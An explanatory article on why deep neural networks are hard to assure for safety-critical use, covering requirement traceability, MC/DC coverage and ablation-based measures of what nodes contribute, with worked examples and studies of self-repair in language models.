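# Why deep neural networks are hard to assure: the problem of knowing what each node contributes

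## What assurance requires and what a neural network consists of

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns input numbers into output numbers through many small units of arithmetic, called nodes or neurons. A deep neural network has several layers of nodes, and the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. Developers choose a design, collect examples of the outputs they want, and run a training program that adjusts the numbers inside the network until its outputs come close to the examples. Nobody writes down the rule that links inputs to outputs. Training has worked better than hand-written rules in computer vision, for instance at finding pedestrians in camera images, and manufacturers would like to use it in cars, aircraft and medical devices.

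Before a product goes into use in these industries, somebody has to show that it will do what it should. With ordinary software, part of the evidence comes from tracing each requirement to the lines of code that meet it. A trained network has no such lines. Its behaviour comes from many nodes acting together, and it is hard to say what any one of them contributes.

### What counts as assurance

*Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a short guide from the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), defines assurance as a compelling case that a system or an algorithm is trustworthy. The evidence shows that failure is unlikely but does not guarantee against it. How much evidence is enough depends on the use. An airliner that crosses the Atlantic for decades needs far more evidence than a handful of machines that run for an afternoon, because risk grows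 with the likelihood of a failure, the harm it would do and the hours in which it could happen.

Much of the evidence comes from verification and validation. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, while validation checks whether it meets its users' needs. Suppose a specification requires a car to start braking 10 metres before an obstacle. A car that does so passes verification, but it fails validation if it needs 20 metres to stop. Verification cannot reveal this mistake because the mistake is in the specification.

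Developers present the evidence in an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is fit for a stated use. When the claim is about safety, they call it a safety case. Some of the evidence concerns the process (which procedures the team adopted and whether it followed them), and some concerns the product and comes mostly from tests. Dstl advises looking for evidence against the system as well as for it, and being suspicious when a search for failures finds none.

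The assurance argument has to connect tests of small functions to a claim about a whole car. In conventional engineering, engineers do this through requirements. They break a broad statement of intent into more precise ones, test those, and use the results to support the broad statement. Dstl finds this much harder with AI, where high-level requirements influence the implementation only indirectly and the pieces of evidence "just don't join together as well".

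### Tracing a requirement through ordinary code

Suppose a carmaker's top-level requirement is that the car shall not drive into a stationary obstacle at low speed. A programmer cannot code this directly because it does not specify how close the car may get. Engineers therefore refine it into a low-level requirement, REQ_12: if an obstacle is less than 10 metres ahead and the car is moving, apply the brakes. Under DO-178C, the main standard for software on civil aircraft, a requirement is refined enough when a programmer can write the source code from it without further information, as is the case with REQ_12.

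```
# REQ_12
if distance < 10 and speed > 0:
    brake = True
```

The comment in the first line is the trace. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) describes the practice similarly, with an engineer looking up the code and the requirement and typing the identifier above the function. The comment proves nothing by itself, but somebody had to think about why the code is there to write it, and the link can be followed in both directions. Following these links can reveal code with no requirement, which may be superfluous or do something nobody asked for, and requirements with no code, often because somebody forgot them.

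Regulated industries require such links. According to *ReqToCode* (2026), developers working under the standards for cars (ISO 26262), medical devices (IEC 62304) or aircraft (DO-178C) must be able to trace every requirement to its implementation and verification, and to show this to an auditor. There is some experimental evidence that the links also help programmers. *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues, 2017) includes a report by Patrick Mäder on 71 people who repeated real programming tasks, half of the tasks with trace links and half without. With the links, they worked 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions. The experiment did not test whether traced systems are safer.

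The benefit for assurance is clearest when something goes wrong. If the car fails to brake at 8 metres, an engineer can trace REQ_12 to a single statement, find that a colleague typed 1 instead of 10, correct it, and argue that the rest of the program is unchanged.

### A network small enough to compute by hand

A node multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. The result is the node's activation. A common activation function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Nodes between the network's input and output are called "hidden" nodes, a name that refers only to their position.

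Now give the car two obstacle sensors, x1 and x2, each of which reads 1 for an obstacle and 0 for a clear road. REQ_20 states that the output shall be 1 when the sensors disagree and 0 when they agree. A network with two hidden nodes can do it:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 - 1)
y  = h1 - 2·h2
```

Cinar and Gaussier (2017) teach this textbook network in lecture slides that draw on the book *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville. The table shows all four cases, and its last column gives the output after an engineer removes h2 by setting it to zero.

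| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y | y without h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

A network without hidden nodes cannot do this job. *Learning Internal Representations*, an early text on training networks, uses the problem as the classic example of that limit. If a plain weighted sum is 0 when both sensors read 0, and 1 when either alone reads 1, it must be 2 when both read 1.

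The node h1 counts the sensors that report an obstacle, and h2 is above zero only when both do. Neither node measures disagreement, which the network computes only at the output, by subtracting twice h2 from h1. Without h2 the network is still right in three cases out of four, so a tester who skipped the last row would conclude that h2 does nothing. Without h1, only the case of two clear sensors comes out right. Although every step of the calculation is visible, an engineer who wants to label the responsible node REQ_20 has no good place to put the label, because meeting the requirement depends on both nodes and the weights that combine them.

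Other weights in the same design can divide the work differently:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 - x2)
h2 = ReLU(x2 - x1)
y  = h1 + h2
```

The four outputs are the same as before, but h1 is now above zero only when the first sensor alone reports an obstacle, and h2 only when the second alone does. Each node therefore meets a recognisable half of REQ_20, and a trace to each would make sense. Whether people can label the nodes of a trained network in this way depends on which weights training happens to produce. The two networks also give different outputs for some inputs outside the table. If both sensors read 0.5, and so agreed, the network that counts obstacles would output 1 and the other would output 0.

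### What the design fixes, what training fixes, and what "opaque" means

The architecture is the design that developers fix before training, which here is two inputs, one layer of two ReLU nodes, and one output. Training then sets nine numbers, six weights and three biases. Changing one of these can change which requirement the network meets. If the −2 in the counting network were −1, the four outputs would be 0, 1, 1, 1. The network would then report an obstacle whenever at least one sensor detects one, so it would fail REQ_20 when both do.

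The program that runs the network is identical in both versions. Aravantinos and Diehl point out that training in general changes values in the computer's memory and leaves the code alone. A reviewer who reads only the code would have to give both versions the same verdict.

Developers influence the weights indirectly. They supply the examples and write a loss function, which is a formula for how wrong an output is. The training program tries to reduce this error. Dstl gives the example of a road-sign reader, whose loss function should assign a higher penalty to mistaking a stop sign for a 50 mph sign than to other errors. After training, the developers test the network, change the design or the settings, and train again until the results satisfy them. When a test fails, they can't trace the failure to a faulty line of code, and it can be difficult to know what to change.

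This is the sense in which engineers call a network opaque. Markus Borg, Cristofer Englund and Boris Durán, in the collection by Antoniol and colleagues, use the word for a model that nobody can put through a code review or test exhaustively, because its behaviour is spread over often hundreds of millions of weights. Anyone with the file can print every weight and compute every activation for a given input. A company may keep the file secret, but publishing it would not make the network less opaque. Engineers would still lack a description, much shorter than the calculation itself, that links the weights to the requirement, whereas for two nodes they can write one in a paragraph.

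Another difficulty is specifying what the network should do. In *Assuring Safety-Critical Machine Learning Enabled Systems*, Goodloe, of NASA's Langley Research Center, describes a network that sorts pictures of birds and asks what would constitute a specification of a hummingbird. Conventional assurance depends on what he calls actionable specifications, which are precise enough to refine into program logic and to check. For many perception tasks, the only specification is a large set of examples. Aravantinos and Diehl go further, arguing that a requirement that calls for a network generally cannot be refined into low-level requirements at all. If it could, engineers would split the task into parts and program those by hand. They attribute this more to the tasks people give networks than to networks themselves.

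The sensor example shows that the two difficulties are independent. REQ_20 is completely precise, and a programmer could meet it in one line of code, yet the counting network has no node to trace it to. A perfect definition of a pedestrian would therefore make testing easier without making the inside of the network easier to understand. Engineers who understood every node would still have to decide what counts as a pedestrian.

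### A completeness rule made for branching code

Traces show that each requirement has its code. An assessor also wants to know whether the tests have exercised all of the code, since untested code could do something unintended. For the most critical aircraft software, the measure is modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains it in terms of conditions and decisions. In the braking rule, "distance < 10" and "speed > 0" are conditions, and the expression that joins them is a decision. The tests must make every condition and every decision both true and false, and must show that each condition can change the decision on its own.

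Three tests do this for REQ_12. With an obstacle at 5 metres and the car moving, the brakes come on. With the obstacle still at 5 metres but the car at rest, they stay off, which isolates the effect of speed. With the car moving and the obstacle at 50 metres, they also stay off, which isolates the effect of distance. MC/DC needs at least n + 1 tests for a decision with n inputs, while testing every combination takes 2 to the power n. For 36 inputs, the minimum is 37 tests, while testing every combination would take about 69 billion, or nearly 22 years at a hundred tests a second. Hayhurst and colleagues cite real avionics code with decisions of that size. NASA requires full MC/DC coverage for its safety-critical software.

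Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, argued that MC/DC fails for neural networks in one of two ways, depending on the activation function. If the function is smooth, like the arctangent, a node contains no if-then-else branch, so any single test satisfies MC/DC. If it is ReLU, every node branches on whether its sum is above zero. The number of possible branch combinations then grows exponentially with the number of nodes, which makes full coverage intractable.

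The claim about smooth functions is sound, but the claim about ReLU does not follow from MC/DC as Hayhurst and colleagues define it. A ReLU node makes a decision with one condition, so MC/DC requires only that tests produce both outcomes. Forty nodes therefore need at most 80 tests, provided that some input switches each node on and another switches it off. The exponential number, about a trillion for forty nodes, is the number of on-off patterns of the whole network, and MC/DC does not require testing all of them.

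Yet the easy version is no more useful. In the counting network, setting both sensors to 0 and then both to 1 switches both nodes off and on. These two tests give complete coverage, and the correct output is 0 each time. If the signs of the output weights are reversed, so that y = 2·h2 − h1, the faulty network still passes both tests but returns −1 instead of 1 whenever the sensors disagree. Goodloe says that meeting a related measure, which requires the tests to activate every node, is "not difficult, but not very meaningful either". Cheng and colleagues were therefore right to doubt MC/DC as evidence about a network, though with ReLU the problem is that it is too easy to satisfy. *Structural test coverage criteria for deep neural networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2019) proposes new criteria for networks, inspired by MC/DC.

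### Proposed replacements for the missing trace

Cheng and colleagues proposed tracing each node to a feature instead of tracing each requirement to code. For each node, developers would state the input condition that activates it. In the counting network, the label for h2 would be "both sensors report an obstacle". Such a label can be true without determining what the network does, because it leaves out how later nodes use the signal. When the −2 became −1, both hidden nodes kept their labels, but the network stopped meeting REQ_20. Cheng and colleagues' case study was a motion predictor for motorway driving, on which they also tried mathematical proof. They found that the available techniques made the network only partly understandable.

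Aravantinos and Diehl instead trace the requirement to the training data. They reason that low-level requirements are whatever suffices to write the code, which for a network means the training data, the architecture and the training settings. Tracing "the function shall recognise obstacles in urban areas" to a million urban photographs would be useless, because it would not justify any particular photograph. They therefore add an intermediate model of the domain that divides "urban" into parts such as one-way streets and roundabouts, and trace each photograph to its part. The division must be fine enough to justify individual photographs but coarse enough that every part has enough of them, and they give no rule for choosing the level of detail.

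A well-made model of this kind can expose a gap in the data, such as a city without roundabouts, but it cannot show what the network learned from the data. An anonymous reviewer for a 2019 safety conference, which rejected the paper, objected that the domain model gives no confidence that the trained network will meet its high-level requirements. The objection is fair, because all four rows of the sensor table could be traced to REQ_20 and training could still stop at the wrong weight.

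Aravantinos and Diehl also want a record of the developers' decisions that links each new version of the network to the previous one and to the score it had to beat. This record would show why version 12 replaced version 11, but not whether version 12 is good enough. They concede that a developer could cheat by presenting the final version as a lucky first attempt.

Borg, Englund and Durán ask where a trace from a safety requirement should end. The possibilities they name include training examples, an interpretable model of the network, and a "safety cage" around it. A cage can be ordinary code that checks the network's outputs and overrules dangerous ones, so REQ_12 would again trace to a readable line of code. Dstl accepts that a trustworthy monitor like this reduces the confidence needed in the network itself, but not to zero, because a car that the monitor keeps parked most of the time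 is of little use.

A more recent proposal verifies the network as a whole instead of examining its nodes. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), which addresses aviation guidance for machine learning, describes a method in which developers restrict the inputs to a grid of separate values, run the network on every allowed combination, compare each output with a known correct answer, and correct the discrepancies. The four-row table for the sensors is a small example of this method, and it is conclusive for REQ_20 as long as the sensors can only read 0 or 1. It doesn't cover readings of 0.5, where the two sensor networks would differ. The method also requires a correct answer for every input and few enough inputs for a computer to test them all. Even a black-and-white image of 10 by 10 pixels has about 10 to the power 30 possible settings, which is too many to test.

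Engineers have neither a full trace nor a full sweep for a network that works on camera images, so they look for other evidence. Simulation runs the system in an artificial environment, where developers can observe its behaviour in situations too rare or too dangerous to stage on a road. Explainability methods describe in human-readable terms why the network produced a particular output. Instrumentation in the system records or checks its inputs, internal activations and outputs.

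## Measuring what a node contributes by changing it

Removing h2 from the counting network changed one of its four outputs. Researchers run the same experiment on networks with millions of nodes. They overwrite a node's activation while the network processes an input, let the later layers compute as usual, and compare the new output with the old one. They count the difference as the node's contribution. It depends on the value they write in, the input, and the other nodes' activations.

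### What to write in place of an activation

Let f(x) be the network's output for input x, and a(x) the node's activation for that input. If a value v replaces the activation, the effect is

```
effect = f(x) - f(x with a set to v)
```

The common methods differ only in how they choose v:

```
zero ablation        v = 0
mean ablation        v = the average of a over a reference set of inputs
resampling ablation  v = a(x'), where x' is another input drawn at random
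patching             v = a(x'), where x' is a partner input chosen on purpose
```

For a pedestrian detector, the partner input could be the same street photographed without the pedestrian.

Running a large network again for every node takes a long time, so engineers often estimate the effect from the gradient, ∂f/∂a, which is the rate at which the output changes when the activation changes slightly:

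```
effect ≈ (a(x) - v) · ∂f/∂a
```

One backward pass gives this rate for every node. The estimate is exact if the output changes linearly as the activation moves from a(x) to v, but can be badly wrong otherwise. For example, an alarm output that is already at its maximum can have a gradient of zero with respect to a node even though removing that node would silence the alarm.

The counting network, y = h1 − 2·h2, shows how much the choice of v matters. The average of h2 over the four inputs is 0.25.

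| x1 | x2 | y | y with h2 set to zero | y with h2 set to its average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |

Under zero ablation, h2 matters for one input. Under mean ablation, it matters for all four, because the average is too low where the node is active and too high where it is inactive. Both columns are correct, but they measure the effects of different changes, replacing h2 with zero and replacing it with its average.

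Language models have no neutral value that means a component is absent. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect a component's resting state to be zero. One of the alternatives it lists is optimal ablation, which sets the component to whichever constant harms the model's performance least.

*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports how much the choice of replacement value changes the results in a transformer, the architecture of today's language models. The experiment began with a set of components that a method had identified as responsible for a prediction. Replacing those components quickly broke the prediction, and the choice between zero, mean and resampled values changed that result by only seven points. The reverse test kept the selected components and replaced everything else. The prediction then survived in 33% of cases with zeros and in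 3% with resampled values. An engineer would use the reverse test to show that a set of components is enough to do a job, but its result depends far more on the replacement value.

### One alarm and two nodes

Suppose that two nodes, A and B, feed an alarm, and that both have an activation of 1 because there is a pedestrian ahead. In one network either node is enough to set off the alarm, and in another the alarm needs both:

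```
either suffices:  alarm = 1 if A + B is at least 1, otherwise 0
both needed:      alarm = 1 if A + B is at least 2, otherwise 0
```

If either node, A or B, is enough to trigger the alarm, ablating just one leaves the alarm on. Each node therefore seems to do nothing when tested alone, yet ablating both silences the alarm. If the alarm needs both nodes, ablating either one silences it, so each appears responsible for the whole alarm. The separate effects add up to 0 in the first network and 2 in the second, although the alarm only goes from 0 to 1.

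The Shapley value repairs this arithmetic. It comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players, and *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (2022) applies it to a network by treating each node as a player. Start with all the nodes ablated and restore them one at a time. Each node earns the change in output that occurs when it joins, and its Shapley value is its average earnings over all possible orders. If v(S) is the output when only the nodes in the set S are working, and n is the number of nodes, node i has the value

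```
φ(i) = sum over all sets S without i of
       |S|! (n - |S| - 1)! / n!  ·  [ v(S with i) - v(S) ]
```

The fraction in front is the share of orders in which exactly the nodes in S come before i. Two nodes can join in only two orders. If either node alone can set off the alarm, A contributes 1 when it joins first and 0 when it joins second. If the alarm needs both, A contributes 0 when it joins first and 1 when it joins second. A's average contribution is 1/2 in both networks, and so is B's.

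| Measurement on node A | Either suffices | Both needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate A while B works | 0 | 1 |
| Restore A while B is ablated | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value (the average of the two) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The values now add up to 1, as they should, but the averaging has removed the difference between the networks. *Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality* (2024) gives the general rule for two contributors. Each contributor's Shapley value is what it alone supplies, plus half of what the two supply redundantly and half of what they supply only together. The difference between the networks matters to a safety engineer because one alarm still works after losing a node, while the other has two single points of failure.

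The Shapley value can still find nodes that matter. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) applied it to the image classifier Inception-v3. Removing the 30 filters with the highest values destroyed its accuracy. (A filter is a group of nodes that apply the same weights at different places in the image.) They had to estimate the values from samples because the number of sets doubles with every node, which made exact calculation impossible.

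Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, keep the range of a component's effects instead of averaging them. They measure how much the component adds on its own, and the least and most it can add depending on which other components, if any, are present. The least it adds is its unique part. Redundancy is what it adds alone minus the least, and synergy is the most minus what it adds alone. A has a redundancy of 1 and a synergy of 0 for the alarm that needs only one node, and a redundancy of 0 and a synergy of 1 for the alarm that needs both.

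Aghilar and colleagues prove that giving each pair of nodes one score, positive for synergy and negative for redundancy, fails for a function with three inputs that outputs 1 when an odd number of them are on. If one input is random, the other two give no information about the output, so some standard scores are zero for every pair even though the output depends on all three inputs. Other scores spread the three-way effect over the pairs and show pairwise interactions that do not exist. The proof covers this kind of function, not all networks, but the sensor requirement REQ_20 is the two-input version, so the case is not unusual.

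### A node whose activation never changes

Suppose the alarm that needs both nodes also has a third input, C, whose activation is 1 for every image, and the alarm's threshold is raised from 2 to 3. The alarm behaves exactly as before. Setting C to zero stops the alarm from ever going off, so under zero ablation C looks as important as A and B. Setting C to its average changes nothing, because C is always 1.

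*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference by splitting an activation into its average over a reference set and its variation around that average. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the variation, which C does not have.

Whether C matters depends on why the engineer is asking. If a memory fault could set C to zero, an analysis of hardware faults has to include C, because the alarm would fail. But C carries no information about pedestrians, so the engineer would be wrong to conclude from the alarm's failure that C detects them. Zero ablation alone would not reveal this mistake.

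### Self-repair in language models

Trained networks also contain components that can stand in for one another. The best-studied example is in GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". It scores every possible next word, and experimenters measure the margin, which is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". They ablate attention heads, which copy information from earlier words to the current position. GPT-2 small has 144 of them.

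In 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues identified three heads, the name movers, that write the correct name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that ablating all three lowers the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29. It also raises the direct contribution of eight other heads, which Wang's team had called backup name movers, from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

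*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) traces the later history. McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation between whole layers of a larger model, Chinchilla 7B, and named it the Hydra effect. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda attributed part of self-repair to normalisation, a step that rescales the signals inside the model, and part to nodes that normally work against the ablated component. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

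Part of the difficulty lies in the measurement. Patching can run in two directions. An experimenter can start from the normal sentence and overwrite one head with its activation from a corrupted sentence, or start from the corrupted sentence and restore one head to its normal activation. The two alarms show that the answers can be opposite, since overwriting A gives 0 and 1 where restoring it gives 1 and 0. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, put this into a formula:

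```
effect of overwriting = effect of restoring + interaction
```

The interaction is the part of a component's effect that depends on the state of the rest of the network. It is −1 for the alarm that either node can trigger and +1 for the alarm that needs both. Interactions are hard to avoid in a transformer because every component adds its output to a running total that later components take as input, so information can always bypass the component being tested.

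Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for every head of GPT-2 small on 1,000 sentence pairs. Restoring head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9), one of the name movers, raises the margin by 2.575, the most of any head, but overwriting it lowers the margin by only 0.294, the same pattern as in the alarm with a spare node. When the corrupted sentence swaps the two names, the heads rank in nearly the same order in both directions, with a correlation of 0.919. When it uses names that do not repeat, the correlation drops to 0.509, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it is 0.15. An engineer picking the most important heads would therefore choose different ones depending on the direction.

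They also ablated whole groups of heads, including the 26-head circuit that Wang and colleagues had described for this task. Ablating those 26 heads lowers the margin by 4.75, while ablating all 144 lowers it by only 3.68. The other heads help when the circuit is intact, but push the model towards the wrong name when it is ablated. Measuring each head's effect separately, however carefully, would not predict this.

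Some benchmarks for these methods use small transformers that a compiler builds from a known program, so that the right answer is available. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction in 99 of 129 such networks. A method can therefore do well on these benchmarks and still fail on a trained network, where interactions are common.

### The dose experiment

A single ablation compares only two states, so it cannot show whether a backup component switches on when another fails or was active all along. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed a component's signal in steps.

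They used four open language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, and asked each whether statements were true or false. Every true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. The margin was the average score of the right answer's words minus that of the wrong answer's words. In each model, one or two nodes, the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the model's total effect on the verdict.

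Suppose that a core node has activation a(x) on a statement and a(x') on its partner. Any value v that an experimenter writes into the node then corresponds to a dose, λ:

```
m = (a(x) + a(x')) / 2      the midpoint
Δ = a(x') - a(x)            the difference
λ = 2(m - v) / Δ            the dose
```

At λ = 1 the node has its normal activation, at λ = 0 it no longer distinguishes the two statements, and at λ = −1 it has its activation for the partner statement. Suppose a node gives 3 for the true statement and 1 for the false one. Setting it to 2 is a dose of 0. Zero ablation, which is supposed to remove the signal, is a dose of −2 for the true statement. This goes past a full swap, so the node sends the rest of the network a stronger signal of falsehood than it does for the false statement.

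Mean ablation is better on average, but not for every pair. If the node's overall average is 2 and a pair's activations are 2.6 and 2.4, mean ablation gives a dose of −5. In the experiment, the dose reached 5.1 in magnitude. Resampling from a balanced set of statements makes roughly no change about half the time and roughly a full swap the other half. In all three methods, the strength of the intervention depends on the data and varies from input to input.

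With the core held at a chosen dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured what a later component contributes. They overwrote its activation with the one it has on the partner statement, under the matching dose, and recorded how far the margin fell. They call this drop E. It is positive if the component supports the right answer and negative if it works against it. Plotted against the dose, E came close to a straight line:

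```
E = own + γλ
```

Here "own" is what the component contributes when the core gives no signal, and γ is how strongly its contribution follows the core. A component is a relay if γ is positive, meaning it passes the core's signal on, and a counterweight if γ is negative, meaning it pushes harder against the right answer when the core supports that answer more strongly.

One Mistral node has an own value of −0.393 and a γ of −0.398. On the fitted line, it lowers the margin by 0.79 in the intact model, by 0.39 when the core's signal is removed, and by almost nothing when the signal is reversed. By this fit, the node already works against the answer in the intact model, and removing the signal reduces that effect. A researcher doing an ordinary ablation study would compare the first two values and interpret the improvement of 0.40 as the node repairing the damage.

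Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 components that the core can influence, 54 of them single nodes and most of the rest parts of attention heads. For 68 of the 81 (52 counterweights and 16 relays), the slope γ was reliably different from zero. Of the other 13, seven had slopes indistinguishable from zero and six narrowly missed the threshold. The result for the 68 is evidence that they respond to the core, but it doesn't show that each responds in a straight line, because the test looked only at the slope. For one component in the Qwen model, a straight line explained only 7% of the variance.

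To test whether the response is a straight line, Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then compared their predictions with new measurements at 1/2 and −1/2. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model. This is good support for a gradual response and counts against an abrupt switch in the components they tested. It does not show that the response is a straight line, because the new doses lie between the old ones. The curvature was small, but a curve through the three original points fitted the new measurements about six times better than the line did, and joining neighbouring measurements fitted them four times better. Beyond a dose of −1, the response levels off and the line no longer fits.

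They also returned to GPT-2 small and its name movers. Of the ten heads that the core could influence, seven followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. The strongest by far was head 10.7, which other researchers had already found to suppress the word the model is about to predict. Among the backup heads, 11.2 and 10.2 had the steepest slopes. Vaidyanathan and colleagues, using a different method, also found that 11.2 hurts the intact model and helps once the name movers are gone, and that the effect of 10.2 rises from 0.05 to 0.31. Three of the backup heads they examined barely changed, so heads labeled "backup" can behave quite differently from one another.

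Ahmad and colleagues present the standing counterweight as the only explanation of self-repair, but their evidence supports it only for many components on a true-or-false task with a one-word answer and for seven heads in a small, older model. They chose the 81 components because their output weights favour or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the ratio of 52 to 16 is weak evidence about networks in general. They also accept that their results don't rule out a component that has almost no link to the core in normal use and becomes active only after an ablation.

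### Looking for backups on purpose

The method of Gong and colleagues is aimed at exactly such silent components. An engineer first names the components whose failure is of interest, the primary set. The method then ablates each remaining component twice, once with the primary set working and once with it ablated, and scores the growth in its effect:

```
score(u) = effect of ablating u, with the primary set ablated
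         - effect of ablating u, with the primary set working
```

If either node can trigger the alarm and A is the primary set, B scores 1 − 0 = 1. A node with no connection to the alarm scores 0 − 0 = 0. Ablating either B or the unconnected node alone in the intact network would give 0. Gong and colleagues prove that, in general, a silent backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as long as the primary set works. Measuring the intact network more carefully therefore cannot distinguish them.

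A test on GPT-2 small, with the three name movers as the primary set, measured how well the new score ranks the eight documented backups above the other heads. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The new score reached an AUC of 0.941, against 0.665 for the best method that uses only the intact model. Replacing the name movers with other sets of three heads whose failure does similar damage lowered the AUC to about 0.40. The score therefore depends on which components fail, not just on how much the model's performance drops.

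They then tested whether the heads they found compensate for the loss of the name movers. After ablating the name movers, they froze the eight top-scoring heads at their outputs from the intact model, so that these heads could not compensate. The margin fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 when they froze eight random heads.

The results are weaker elsewhere. Across twelve tests on four mechanisms, the scores agreed with an independent measure of repair in eleven, but the average correlation was only 0.123. In eight other models, the heads the method selected were more useful than random ones in all eight and more useful than the next most obvious candidates in five. Somebody also has to supply the primary set. The method can identify which heads take over if that set fails, but to find out which heads have a backup, an engineer would have to repeat it for every set of heads that might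 fail.

Gong and colleagues describe dormant heads that become active after an ablation, while Ahmad and colleagues describe opposing effects that were already present. These accounts conflict less than their wording suggests, since a component that offsets others less after the ablation can also have a larger effect than it had before. Both accounts pose the same practical problem for assurance, because a component's effect in the working network is a poor guide to its effect after something else has changed.

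### Every subset of twelve nodes

When a group of nodes is small enough, an experimenter can test every subset of it instead of choosing between methods. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, did this for groups of 12 nodes, testing all 4,096 (2^12) subsets of each group. Yavuz was investigating what demonstrations like one by the company Goodfire prove. In that demonstration, removing 18 nodes from the language model Qwen3-32B changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba", while removing 18 random nodes did not. Yavuz did not test Goodfire's 18 nodes.

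In one study, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities, each with two options. Yavuz selected the 12 nodes by their effect under zero ablation, and the group then passed every usual check:

- Setting the 12 nodes to zero cut the margin by 27%, while 12 random nodes had almost no effect.
- The effects of the nodes added up almost perfectly, and no pair interacted noticeably.
- The same group cut the margin by 24% on ten new questions.

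When Yavuz replaced the activations of these 12 nodes with the ones they have on other capital questions, the answers did not change at all. The activations were nearly constant, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical variation of 0.12 between questions. These nodes are a real example of node C. The model depends on their steady signal, but there is no evidence that the signal is related to Paris or Stockholm. Many reports would skip the replacement test and call these the nodes for capital cities.

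In another study, Yavuz used two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, and the intermediate answer is Simba. Yavuz patched 12 nodes with the activations they have when the model is asked only who the main character is. The model then scored the intermediate answer higher in 10 of 11 questions for Qwen3-1.7B, 10 of 11 for Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 for Gemma-3-1B. Patching 12 random nodes never had this effect.

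The full group was rarely necessary. For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had 4 nodes in Qwen, 8 in Llama and 7 in Gemma, and for some other questions a single node was enough. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the answer, two subsets with no nodes in common could each change it alone.

Such alternatives were more common when the model's confidence in its answer was lower. They existed in 13 of 15 cases with a margin below 4, and in 4 of 13 cases with a larger one. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, so the pattern is tentative and needs follow-up. It is plausible, though, because a small intervention is enough to change an answer with a narrow margin.

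These groups were more specific to their questions than the capital-city nodes were. When a question was rephrased, the subsets ranked in almost the same order of strength, and the group had little effect on different questions. But part of the effect came from disruption. Activations from an unrelated two-step question, which carried no information about Simba, also lowered the margin by around 85% to 92%, nearly enough to change the answer.

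The study is a pilot with at most 11 two-step questions per model, and its models have between 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, far fewer than the models companies sell today. Yavuz used the models' scores to count the non-overlapping subsets and did not check the subsets in generated text. The selection favoured nodes with a visible effect of their own, so it may have missed nodes that matter only in combination. One example is enough to show that a group can pass the usual checks for the wrong reason, and the experiment shows this convincingly, but how often it happens in large networks is unknown.

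### Claiming that a node is responsible for a safety function

Suppose an assurance case for a car states that node 412 is responsible for detecting pedestrians, and the evidence is that the car no longer brakes for them when engineers set the node to zero. This shows that braking depended on node 412 for the images in the test, but the node may not carry any information about pedestrians, as the capital-city nodes show. To find out, the engineers would have to take an image with a pedestrian and replace the node's activation with its activation for the same street without a pedestrian, then separately with its activations for other streets that have one. If the node signals pedestrians, the car should stop braking after the first replacement but still brake after the second.

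If braking continues without node 412, the node may be irrelevant, or another node may be compensating for its removal. In a layer of 1,000 nodes, checking whether any single node compensates means testing 999 pairs for node 412 and 499,500 for the whole layer. The layer has about 166 million groups of three, each of which needs a run on every test image. Gradients can shorten the list of candidates, but they are least reliable where one node masks another's effect. Engineers can test every subset of a dozen nodes, as Yavuz did, but they first have to choose which dozen to test.

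The engineers could more easily defend the narrower claim that setting a particular group of nodes to particular values changes the braking decision on a described set of images. They could also state how confident the network was before the change. Yavuz recommends reporting that confidence, the sizes of the subsets that are enough on their own, and a control that uses activations from other inputs, in addition to the usual control with random nodes. Whether single nodes are the right parts to make claims about is a separate dispute.

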